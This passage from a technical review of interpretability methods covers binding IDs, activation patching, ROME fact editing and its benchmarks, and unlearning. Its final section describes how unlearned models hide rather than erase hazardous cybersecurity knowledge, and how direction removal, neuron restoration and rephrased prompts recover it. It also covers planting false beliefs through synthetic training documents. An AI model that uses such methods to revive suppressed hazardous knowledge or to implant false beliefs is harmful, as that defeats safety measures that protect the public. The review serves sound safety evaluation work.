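Accuracy was 0.99 without any intervention. Swapping one set of labels made the model give the other person's city, and swapping both sets restored the right answers. Damage to the model or a general increase in the probability of "Bangkok" would not produce this pattern. Feng and Steinhardt also corrected for the answer prior when they measured accuracy, by subtracting each answer's median log probability across questions.

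The labels don't contain a country. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones estimated from other tasks. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.31 for random vectors. The labels therefore seem to be reusable tags, and the fact that Alice lives in France's capital depends on a match between two activations, so it would be wrong to claim that one activation stores the whole fact. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that the model solves in another way, so the mechanism isn't universal.

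Estimated labels might work only for the names used to estimate them. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) checks for this by estimating label vectors from half of the entities and testing them on the other half.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) followed such labels through Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to name the drink that one character believes a container holds. In one example the drinks are coffee and beer, and the right answer is "coffee". The researchers wrote a second story with the characters and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks, so the right answer was "tea". They then copied the residual stream at the last token from the second story into the first, one layer at a time.

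Copying the residual stream after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so the stream contained the drink by then. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers the stream apparently contained a pointer, meaning roughly "the drink that comes first", which the model then followed in the original story. Prakash and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had measured only whether "coffee" became less likely.

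We can use the same test on the prompts about keys. Ana's keys are in the drawer in both "Ana drawer, Ben car" and "Ben car, Ana drawer". If we copy an activation from the second prompt into the first, the answer for Ana stays "drawer" if the activation contains "drawer", but changes to "car" if the activation means "look in the second sentence".

Another experiment used two stories with the same sentences in the opposite order. Prakash and colleagues replaced the activation at each drink with the activation at the same drink in the other story. At layers 33 to 38, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". If the activation at "coffee" had identified the character by name, replacing it shouldn't have changed the answer, because coffee was paired with the same character in both stories. The activation must instead have linked the drink to a character through their order of appearance.

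Order matters less when there are many pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of 20 groups of entities and copied the stream at the last token between prompts designed so that each possible mechanism would lead to a different answer. Suppose the original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie, and Tim with tea, and the question is about Tim. The other prompt starts with Joe and ale, then Ann and pie, and the question is about Ann. If the activation copied from the other prompt contains a position, the model will answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it contains Ann's name, the answer will be "ale", and if it points directly to the item, the answer will be "pie". If the copied activation has no effect, the answer will still be "tea".

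In Gemma-2-2b-it, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the model relied more on the name and on a direct pointer to the item. Our example with two owners would therefore overstate the role of order. Even the longer lists are simpler than ordinary text, and studies of facts that change use simpler inputs still. For example, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) covers boxes named by letters, one-token objects and a single swap of contents.

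### Can the model use the fact?

An activation can contain a word that depends on the fact without giving the model a usable fact. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested this by storing statements such as "My dog's name is Pepper" as changes in activations. Jumle ran follow-up messages through Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B with and without the statement before them, and averaged the differences in activations. Jumle then added this average, called a shift, to the activations in new conversations on a related topic without the statement.

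Jumle used three kinds of question to test 12 facts. Some asked for the fact directly. Others needed the fact without asking for it, such as "Write a short birthday message to my sister", which requires her name. The rest were yes/no questions, such as "Is the dog's name Pepper?" and "Is the dog's name Max?", balanced so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often.

When requests needed the fact without asking for it, the shift led to replies that used it properly at most 15% of the time in the smaller model and 12% in the larger one, compared with 96% and 98% when the prompt stated the fact. Doubling the strength of the shift made the models mention the fact much more often, but mostly in loops such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". A test that measured only the probability of "Pepper" would have counted these loops as successes.

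The yes/no questions directly show a raised answer prior. Without the statement, both models answered "no" to every question, which is right half the time. Putting the statement in the prompt raised accuracy to 94%, but the shift didn't improve accuracy at any strength. At double strength in the larger model, the shift increased the margin for the right answer by 0.78 when that answer was "yes" and reduced it by 0.73 when it was "no". The shift therefore made "yes" more likely for nearly any name. If all the right answers had been "yes", the model would have seemed to have learned the fact.

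Jumle also tried three other vectors:

| Vector | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Random vector of the same size | Any disturbance of this size |
| Shift made from a different fact (swapped) | Any stored statement |
| Shift made from a neutral sentence (placebo) | The storage procedure itself |

None of the controls produced the right name, so the effect of the real shift was specific to the stored name. But passing these controls didn't mean the model could use the fact. When Jumle converted the shifts into rankings of possible next words, the stored name reached the top ten only in about the last sixth of the network. The shift seems to contain an instruction to output the name, but not the connection to the dog that would let the model reason with the name.

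Activations may still be able to hold a usable fact. Jumle averaged the shift over many tokens and added the same vector at every position. A model that reads the statement can instead retrieve what it needs for each question. The study covers only two models from one family, and other language models graded the replies, but the result about facts held under every grader that passed a basic check.

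In a follow-up experiment, Jumle tested where a model reads the name from when the statement is in the prompt. Copying the activation at the name's position from a prompt with "Pepper" into one with "Rocky" fully switched the model's preference, while copying the activation at "dog" in the question had no effect. However, each prompt contained only one name, so the model didn't have to link names to animals. A prompt with a dog called Pepper and a cat called Rocky, and a second prompt with the names swapped, would test whether it can.

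The choice of comparison also mattered for preferences. Jumle started with the statement "I can't stand jazz music" and subtracted either the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan", or an average of similar statements about other kinds of music. The shift from subtracting the opposite moved recommendations away from jazz. The shift from subtracting the average moved them towards jazz, because it kept the topic but largely lost the dislike. Comparing opposite statements, like swapping the owners, keeps the topic constant and isolates the relation.

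Another test of use is to change whether the task depends on the fact. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three statements about whether there is a link from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. One instruction was to check whether there is a path from A through B to C, and the other was to check for a direct link from A to C. Mohapatra and Bassett edited the activations at one statement, for example to change "present" to "absent", and compared the effect with two scrambled edits of the same size:

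$$\text{task selectivity} = (\Delta_{\text{edit}} - \Delta_{\text{scrambled}})_{\text{relevant}} - (\Delta_{\text{edit}} - \Delta_{\text{scrambled}})_{\text{irrelevant}}.$$

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the edit had a larger effect when the task depended on the statement. If the edit had only made "true" less likely, it would have done so under both instructions, and the selectivity would have been near zero. Mohapatra and Bassett also made the same attention heads respond to a different statement by changing only an early activation that represented the task. A claim that a head carries a particular contextual fact should therefore specify the task.

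### Scrambling the fact's identity

Owner swaps compare a component's natural activity in two prompts. If a researcher instead fits a direction to the data and edits activations along it, the fitting itself may produce an effect. Eftekharizadeh designed a null to control for this while studying whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint.

Eftekharizadeh gave three models the hint "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. The hint raised the rate at which the models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanations still used the hint. The control prompt was the same length but named a different wrong option, and the answer to be explained was the same for both prompts.

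Eftekharizadeh tested three kinds of evidence, each with its own null:

| Evidence | Null | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the hint's effect | Random components of the same kind from the same layers | The top components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, below the preset minimum of 2 |
| Activations from the answering run change the explanation run | Activations from a run with a different hint | Almost equal effects, 0.194 and 0.189 |
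| A fitted direction predicts which option the hint named | The same fit with the options scrambled | The scrambled direction reproduced most of the largest effect |

In the second row, nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option that run's hint named. An earlier version of the experiment deleted the hint from the control prompt, which shifted the positions of all later words and produced a false effect. Swapping owners avoids this problem if the names have the same number of tokens.

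For the third kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction for each pair of options and removed it from the activations of questions not used in the fit. The fitted directions explained 94 to 97% of the variation between the paired activations. Removing them had the largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, but that effect was only 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the hint. It clearly exceeded the effect of removing a random direction that matched the overall spread of the activations, and many studies would have used no further control.

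Eftekharizadeh then built a scrambled version by shuffling the option labels separately for each training question and repeating the whole fit. The scrambled direction could no longer represent which option the hint had named, but removing it reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The random-direction control did not reveal this because the random direction had not come from the same fitting procedure. Scrambling isn't a perfect control either, since it also changes which pairs of options the fit compares. It is still a much harder test to pass than the random direction, because the scrambled direction keeps most of what the procedure picks up from the data other than which option the hint named.

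We could fit a direction that separates prompts in which Ana's keys are in the drawer from prompts in which they are in the car. We would then shuffle the drawer and car labels, fit a second direction, and compare the effects of removing each direction.

This comparison is only fair if the two edits are about the same size. Directions of equal length can produce very different edits, because removing a direction $v$ of length 1 from an activation $h$ changes it by $|h \cdot v|$. If the activation extends 6 units along the fitted direction and 2 units along the scrambled one, removing the fitted direction is an edit three times as large. Eftekharizadeh found that the two edits were similar in size for the scrambled comparison in Llama-3.2-3B, so a difference in size doesn't explain that result. In other comparisons, the sizes differed by a factor of three or more.

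A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along the fitted direction with its value from the run with the other hint. The effect was only about 0.05% as large as the effect of changing the hint itself, but it exceeded both nulls in every repeat. However, the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and 12 times as large as the random one, which could explain why it had a larger effect.

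The original hint agreed with the answer the model had to explain, and the control hint contradicted it. Another possible explanation for the result is that the model responded to this agreement rather than to the option named. Eftekharizadeh left the criterion unchanged and reported the pass together with both alternative explanations.

### A fact, or a switch between prompt and memory?

Some components may make a model rely more on the prompt, whatever it contains. Removing such a component would make the stated answer less likely in both versions of our prompt. For example, the total push toward "drawer" might fall from 3.7 to 2.2 when Ana's keys are in the drawer, and rise from −2.3 to −0.8 when they are in the car. These effects have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other gives a large score even though the component contains nothing about Ana.

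Swapping owners therefore rules out a switch only if we look at the component's activity. A switch should be about equally active in both prompts, so copying its activation from one to the other will change the answer little. Copying an activation that carries the fact will move the answer towards the other place.

In *IRCAN*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) searched for "context-aware neurons" that help a model follow its prompt when the prompt conflicts with its memory. They scored each MLP neuron with integrated gradients, using its activation on the question alone as the baseline. They kept the neurons that scored highly on the most examples and multiplied their weights by a factor of 2 to 20.

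One test asks the model to end a familiar proverb with a different word. The prompt "Write a quote that ends in the word 'returned': Long absent, soon" should lead to "returned" instead of the usual "forgotten". Strengthening at most 16 neurons raised accuracy from 25% to 56% in LLaMA-2-7B and from 20% to 48% in LLaMA-3-8B. Strengthening or silencing the same number of random neurons made little difference on average over ten repeats.

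The comparison with random neurons shows that the selected ones matter for this task, but not that they hold the stated word. The score compares a prompt with a statement to one without, so it includes every effect of adding text. Keeping neurons that recur across examples also favours those that serve the same function for many facts. Shi and colleagues accept this, and describe their method as "independent of specific knowledge". They were looking for a switch and may well have found one, but the neurons could also have other functions, since strengthening them lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 51% to 37%.

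Kim and Park (2026), in *SCoNE*, point out that such neurons might respond to any retrieved text, whether or not it contains the answer. They gave models a mixture of documents that did and didn't support the answer, and chose five neurons whose attribution scores were high and varied between questions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, strengthening these neurons gave 2 to 3 percentage points higher accuracy on three test sets than strengthening neurons chosen by attribution alone.

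That gain depended on how Kim and Park measured variability. Their measure compares each score with the average for the three questions before it, so it depends on question order. Measures that ignore order barely improved on attribution alone. The results held up when Kim and Park used different samples of questions, but it isn't clear that the measure captures a property of the neurons. Variation between questions also doesn't show that a neuron distinguishes useful documents from useless ones. One could test that by keeping the question and the documents but swapping which person or place each statement is about.

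Random sets of neurons can also be a weak comparison if the selected neurons come from influential layers. *When Context Misleads* (2026), a study of neurons that make models follow misleading examples, uses five random sets from the same layers as the selected neurons as controls, and tests on prompts that were not used in the selection.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied "entropy neurons", which mainly change how confident a model is and have little effect on which words it prefers. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer came from the prompt ("Italy"), from memory ("France") or from neither. They set the entropy neurons in the last layer to their average activations. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons of equal size from that layer.

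Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. The percentages below are the shares of answers from memory, or from neither source, that changed to the prompt's answer, with the average for random sets in brackets:

| Model | Memory to prompt | Neither to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |
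| GPT-2 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |

In four of the five models, the entropy neurons had an unusually large effect on copying, but mainly when the original answer came from neither the prompt nor memory. Answers from memory rarely changed, and in three models they changed less often than with random neurons. Mistral-7B was the only model in which the neurons clearly suppressed the prompt's answer in favour of memory. At most 1% of answers in any model changed source.

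The results are therefore better evidence that entropy neurons have a small influence on copying than that they act as a general switch between prompt and memory. They are even weaker evidence that these neurons store facts. Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons whose outputs barely change the relative scores of possible next words, so these neurons can do little directly to favour "Italy" over "France".

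## Does a successful edit prove that the fact was there?

Some storage claims rest on experiments that change a component's weights rather than its activity during a single run. If rewriting one layer makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, that layer may have held the tower's location, but the edit could also have written a new answer into a layer that never held the old one.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

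The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues developed to test their conclusions from causal tracing. It changes one matrix in one MLP, the matrix $W$ whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. If $k$ is the vector of all the neurons' activations at a token, the MLP's output is $Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that returns the value $Wk$ for the key $k$. Their key is a pattern across all the neurons, whereas in Geva and colleagues' account each neuron has its own key.

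Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the name "Eiffel Tower" through the model after 50 short random openings, and average the activations at the name's last token. This gives $k_*$.
2. Find a new value. Use gradient descent to search for an MLP output $v_*$ at that token that makes the model answer "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a".
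3. Write the new pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Here $C$ records which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$.

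None of these steps involves looking for the old fact. The key depends only on the subject, and the new value is whatever output makes the model answer "Rome".

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose correct answer was still the old one, the old answer was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases after the edit, compared with 78.1% before. When they varied the layer and token, edits worked best in middle layers at the subject's last token, the location causal tracing had identified. Editing attention in late layers changed the answer to the original prompt but not to reworded prompts. They concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

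"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" conjectures that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. If so, an edit to one of these layers should succeed whether or not the layer held the old fact.

### Tracing barely predicts where an edit will work

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Tracing effects and edit success can both peak in the middle layers on average, even if a strong tracing effect at a layer doesn't make an individual fact easier to edit there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues therefore compared the two fact by fact.

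The experiment used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each one. They scored an edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. The average score was 99% at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

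The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in these scores. The tracing effect explained 1.6% by itself, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

Because nearly all the edits succeeded, there was little variation for tracing to explain, apart from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much of the variation unexplained, but tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. Some of its largest contributions were in experiments that trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which closely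 resembles tracing.

Unstable tracing results may be partly responsible. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localisation and editing, reports that tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. These are only a few examples, but a measurement that varies this much would be a poor guide to where to edit a fact.

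Tracing seems to identify a broad region. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary models with ones that generate text by filling in blanks over several steps. In both kinds of model, tracing pointed to early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. In the fill-in-the-blank models, edits worked best at that token and much less well after the subject. Edits also worked across many layers, and the best range overlapped with the traced range but did not match it exactly. Tracing can therefore suggest roughly where to edit facts in general, but it does not identify the layer that holds a particular fact.

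### Why success is weak evidence

All layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another layer contributes. Suppose that layer 15 adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, and that an edit to layer 8 adds 7 to the logit of "Rome". The model may now answer "Rome" even though layer 15 still adds 4 to "Paris". Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do.

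How strongly a successful edit supports a storage claim depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{edit succeeds} \mid \text{the fact is here})}{P(\text{edit succeeds} \mid \text{the fact is elsewhere})}.$$

If edits succeed 99% of the time in a layer that holds the fact and 96% of the time in one that doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.03. A researcher who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the layer held the fact should raise that estimate to only 50.8% after a successful edit. Success shows that the layer can control the answer, which is also true of many layers that don't hold the fact.

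### The best edit at a random place

ROME may not be the best possible edit at every layer, so a location could look special just because ROME works well there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, addressed this by searching for the best edit at each location they tested. They used the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca and studied truthfulness, which is a much broader behaviour than recalling one fact.

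Earlier researchers used probes to select the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. They made the model more truthful by adding the average difference between activity on true and false answers to those heads. Wang and Veitch repeated this edit and compared it with the same edit on 16 sets of random heads. Editing the selected heads worked far better, which seems to be strong evidence that they encode truthfulness.

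Wang and Veitch then replaced the average difference with a trained edit. They used pairs of true and false answers to the same question, and trained the edit to make the true answer more likely relative to the false one, up to a set margin. For a chosen set of heads $S$ in one layer, the edit adds

$$(a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream. Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream, and training sets $a$ and $b_h$.

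When Wang and Veitch edited the 16 selected heads this way, the model became about as truthful and informative as when they trained the edit on all heads. But random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the result for the whole model, though none of the five had scored highly with the probes. The selected heads had therefore looked special largely because the original edit was weak. That edit also relied on the same activity that researchers had used to select the heads, which favoured the selected heads over random ones.

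The single-head result is less local than it sounds, because Wang and Veitch restrict which heads the edit writes through, but the factor $a \cdot o$ can depend on every head in the layer. An edit at a random head might use information about truthfulness from the other heads. A stricter test would also limit $a$ to the chosen head.

Trained edits have the same weakness as powerful probes: they can learn information from the training data that the component doesn't contain. Wang and Veitch used 6,560 pairs of answers, from which an edit could learn a good deal about what true answers look like. Their results are therefore a good reason to distrust successful edits, but they don't prove that the selected heads play no special role. Those heads kept a slight advantage when the model chose among fixed answers instead of writing its own.

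### Did the edit change the fact or only the answer?

On their project page, Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from repeating it by rote. They expect an edited fact to carry over to new wordings and contexts without changing other facts. Niu and colleagues, who had found "knowledge neurons" for grammar, applied stricter tests of this kind to ROME.

They first showed that ROME can also change verb agreement. After an edit, GPT-2 XL continued "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The same change appeared in another sentence about the authors but not in sentences about pilots, so the edit had changed how the model continues text about one subject, not a rule of grammar.

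They then changed facts about capitals and asked about them in reverse. If an edit changes Canada's capital to Rome, the model should also output "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. In GPT-2 XL, at least 96% of the edits worked in the original direction, but only about 24 to 25% worked in reverse. In Llama-2 7B, the figures were 100% and about 33%. They also tested synonyms by changing people's fields of work and asking for their occupations. If someone's field is changed to linguistics, the model should output "linguist" as that person's occupation. This worked 52% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 58% in Llama-2.

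Niu and colleagues take these failures as further support for their view that MLPs don't hold knowledge, but the reversal test supports it only weakly. Meng and colleagues had already noted that the two directions need separate edits because the model stores them separately. Facts learned in ordinary training might therefore fail the same test, and researchers should check how often they do before blaming the edit. In addition, Rome really is the capital of Italy, so the inserted fact competes with a true one.

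Questions that combine the edited fact with another fact are more revealing. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, use the example of changing Microsoft's founder from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. We can then ask which college the founder of Microsoft attended:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Harvard" | The edit has not affected this question |
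| "Reed College" | The model combines the new founder with what it knows about Jobs |
| "Steve Jobs" | The edit promotes "Steve Jobs" even where it makes no sense |

Zhang and colleagues measured how likely the new answer and the right answer were in GPT-J before and after ROME edits. Apart from the edit itself, the questions in this table all have right answers other than the one inserted:

| Question | New answer ("Steve Jobs"), before → after | Right answer, before → after |
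|---|---|---|
| Combines two facts ("Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?") | 0.3% → 41.0% | 5.2% → 18.0% |
| Different fact, same subject ("When was Microsoft founded?") | 0.6% → 54.2% | 7.0% → 1.8% |
| Same relation, different subject ("Who is the founder of Amazon?") | 0.3% → 2.5% | 9.4% → 8.4% |

The edits mostly made the new answer more likely whenever the subject came up. This is probably because ROME's key represents the subject but not the question. The usual specificity test, as in the last row, uses only questions about other subjects, so it doesn't detect this problem. But the edits did more than make the model repeat the new answer, because correct answers to the combined questions also became more likely.

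### What tests of consequences can show

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a larger set of tests called RippleEdits. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Nicholas's siblings include Prince |
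| Combination with a fact about the new answer | Nicholas's profession is a profession of one of Prince's siblings |
| Combination with a fact about another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Nicholas as a sibling |
| Other name | Prince Roger Nelson has Nicholas as a sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Unrelated relation | Prince's mother is unchanged |

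Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. Even so, average accuracy for three editing methods ranged from 38 to 66%. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject, but accuracy on logical consequences was often much lower.

Such failures might mean that the model can't combine facts, edited or not. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) checked this by asking about each fact separately. After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall every fact needed for 84.6% of the multi-step questions, but it answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly, down from 40.5% before the edits. Prompting it to reason in steps raised accuracy after the edits to 19.9%, so the new facts were partly usable when the model retrieved them one at a time.

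It is also useful to compare an edit with stating the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. This shows how well the model can handle the fact's consequences when the fact is available. On RippleEdits, it did better than ROME by 29 percentage points in the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compares several methods on identical RippleEdits questions. Retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored highest, but only 0.40 in GPT-J and 0.44 in Qwen2.5-7B. A low score for an edit is therefore partly due to the model and the questions.

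The gap also appears with methods that don't target a chosen location. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, automatically derived consequences from a database of facts and tested methods such as ROME and fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact. Scores on the consequences were up to 24% lower than scores on the edited facts.

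Passing these tests doesn't show where the old fact was, either. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, including that cakes bake at 450°F. Their tests included asking the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, a more recent method for editing selected weights, did poorly on nearly everything. Training on 40,000 generated documents consistent with the false fact worked much better, and the model often defended the fact when challenged, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. This training doesn't require anyone to know where the model stores baking temperatures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because it works on single statements, so Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into separate sentences for it.

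### Tracing and editing may answer different questions

Hase and colleagues don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing measures which activations can restore the right answer in a damaged run, while editing measures where new weights can change that answer. The best place to write a new fact could differ from the place that supplies the old one. Editing results would count against a tracing result only if holding a fact made a layer easier to edit, and nothing in ROME's three steps requires this.

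This defence also means that edits can't confirm tracing results as easily as Meng and colleagues assumed. If edit success is unrelated to where the old fact is, then success at the traced layer adds no support for the claim that the fact is stored there. The best evidence for that claim is still the tracing, particularly the experiment in which Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs while restoring the stream.

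### When an edit would count as evidence

An edit would be better evidence if it worked at the claimed place and failed at most comparable ones. The comparison places should be the same type of component, at the same token and at a similar depth. All the edits should use the same method and training examples, and change the component's output by the same amount. This amount should be small enough that some edits fail. If nearly all of them succeed, as in Hase and colleagues' main experiment, the results can't distinguish the claimed place from the others.

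Researchers should score the edits on consequences that they didn't use to construct them. These should include questions that combine facts and other questions about the same subject, where the new answer would be wrong. Suppose that an edit at the claimed layer passes 60% of these tests, and that researchers make equally strong edits at 99 random places. If 40 of these do at least as well, the p-value is (1 + 40)/100, or 0.41, and the claimed layer isn't special. If only one does, the p-value is 0.02. (This assumes that the researchers didn't choose the layer because edits worked well there.)

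Even if edits work clearly better at one place in the model than elsewhere, that place might only be easier to write to. For example, a middle layer can add information at the subject's last token before attention heads copy it to the end of the prompt, while a change made after the copying may come too late. A new fact will then be easier to insert at that layer regardless of where the old one was stored. To show that the layer held the old fact, researchers also need evidence from the unedited model, such as the layer's output favouring "Paris" when its input doesn't.

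## What do these controls change for edits meant to make a model safer?

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge, such as a private person's address or instructions for a cyberattack. Many methods search for the components that store the knowledge and edit only those. If the edited components don't store it, the edit can lower the answer's score while the knowledge remains, and it can damage other answers that depend on the same components.

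Suppose that a model knows that Anna, a private citizen, comes from Leeds, and that she asks the developer to remove this. A search finds a component that adds 2.5 to the logit of "Leeds", and the developer deletes it. But this component adds 2.5 to "Leeds" in every question about a British city. Other components, which respond to Anna's name, add another 1.5. With invented numbers, the results are:

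| Question | "London" | "Leeds" before the edit | "Leeds" after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city does Anna come from? | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Which city is home to the opera company Opera North? | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

The edit seems to have worked because the model now answers "London" to the question about Anna, but the part of the model that links Anna to Leeds still adds 1.5. If the question offers only Leeds, York and Cardiff, and nothing favours York or Cardiff, the model will choose Leeds. The edit has also made the model wrong about Opera North, which is in Leeds.

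Asking the model about other people before the edit would have revealed the problem. The component adds 2.5 to "Leeds" for them too, so its specificity for Anna is zero and deleting it can't remove the fact about her.

### Models that seem to have forgotten

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), includes detailed figures from the post.

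Shone and Dunlap tested the models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. In the usual format, where the model picks A, B, C or D, some of the unlearned models got only about 25% right, no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

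The answer prior could explain part of this result. If the right answers are more natural phrases than the wrong ones, a model may rank them first even if it stores no relevant facts. One can measure this effect by deleting the question and ranking the answers again, or by giving the same test to a model that never learned the material.

Another experiment is harder to explain by the answer prior. In models unlearned with the methods K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions push the activations in a common direction. When the researchers removed this direction, the share of questions on which the models ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing one direction can't add information about which of four answers is right, so much of the knowledge must have survived.

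In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning also made some correct answers rank first again. By itself, this is weaker evidence because the restored neurons might reintroduce the answers, just as a patched activation can carry a fact from one run into another.

The methods seem to hide knowledge in two ways. Some make cybersecurity text act as a trigger that disrupts the model's later computation. These methods looked the most successful on the usual test. Four others (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) seem to let the model compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. They do this partly by making neurons that are active on all kinds of text 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times for TAR. A search for the components that changed the score most would find these neurons, even though they clearly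 don't store facts about cybersecurity.

An earlier note from 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found a similar effect. RMU perturbs a model's activations on hazardous prompts. According to the note, it works mostly by filling the residual stream with "junk" on such prompts, which makes the output incoherent, and a simple intervention to clear the junk undid much of RMU's effect.

Even when an edit reaches the neurons behind a fact, the model's new answer can be misleading. For 15 of the 18 facts that Shone and Dunlap tested in their first post, removing the fact took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. After they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. That answer alone doesn't show whether the model has lost the link to García Márquez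 or something is suppressing it.

### How to test whether knowledge remains

The easiest test is to ask in a different way. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but revealed the information when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered the information in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). This is a maximum, so we can't infer from it how often a typical prompt succeeds. Changing the question may help because, as Elhelo and colleagues found, models may use different components for different question formats. An edit to the components used for multiple-choice questions may therefore leave those used for open questions unchanged.

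Prompts can miss knowledge that the model can't easily express. In 2024, Deeb and Roger therefore proposed a test that retrains the model:

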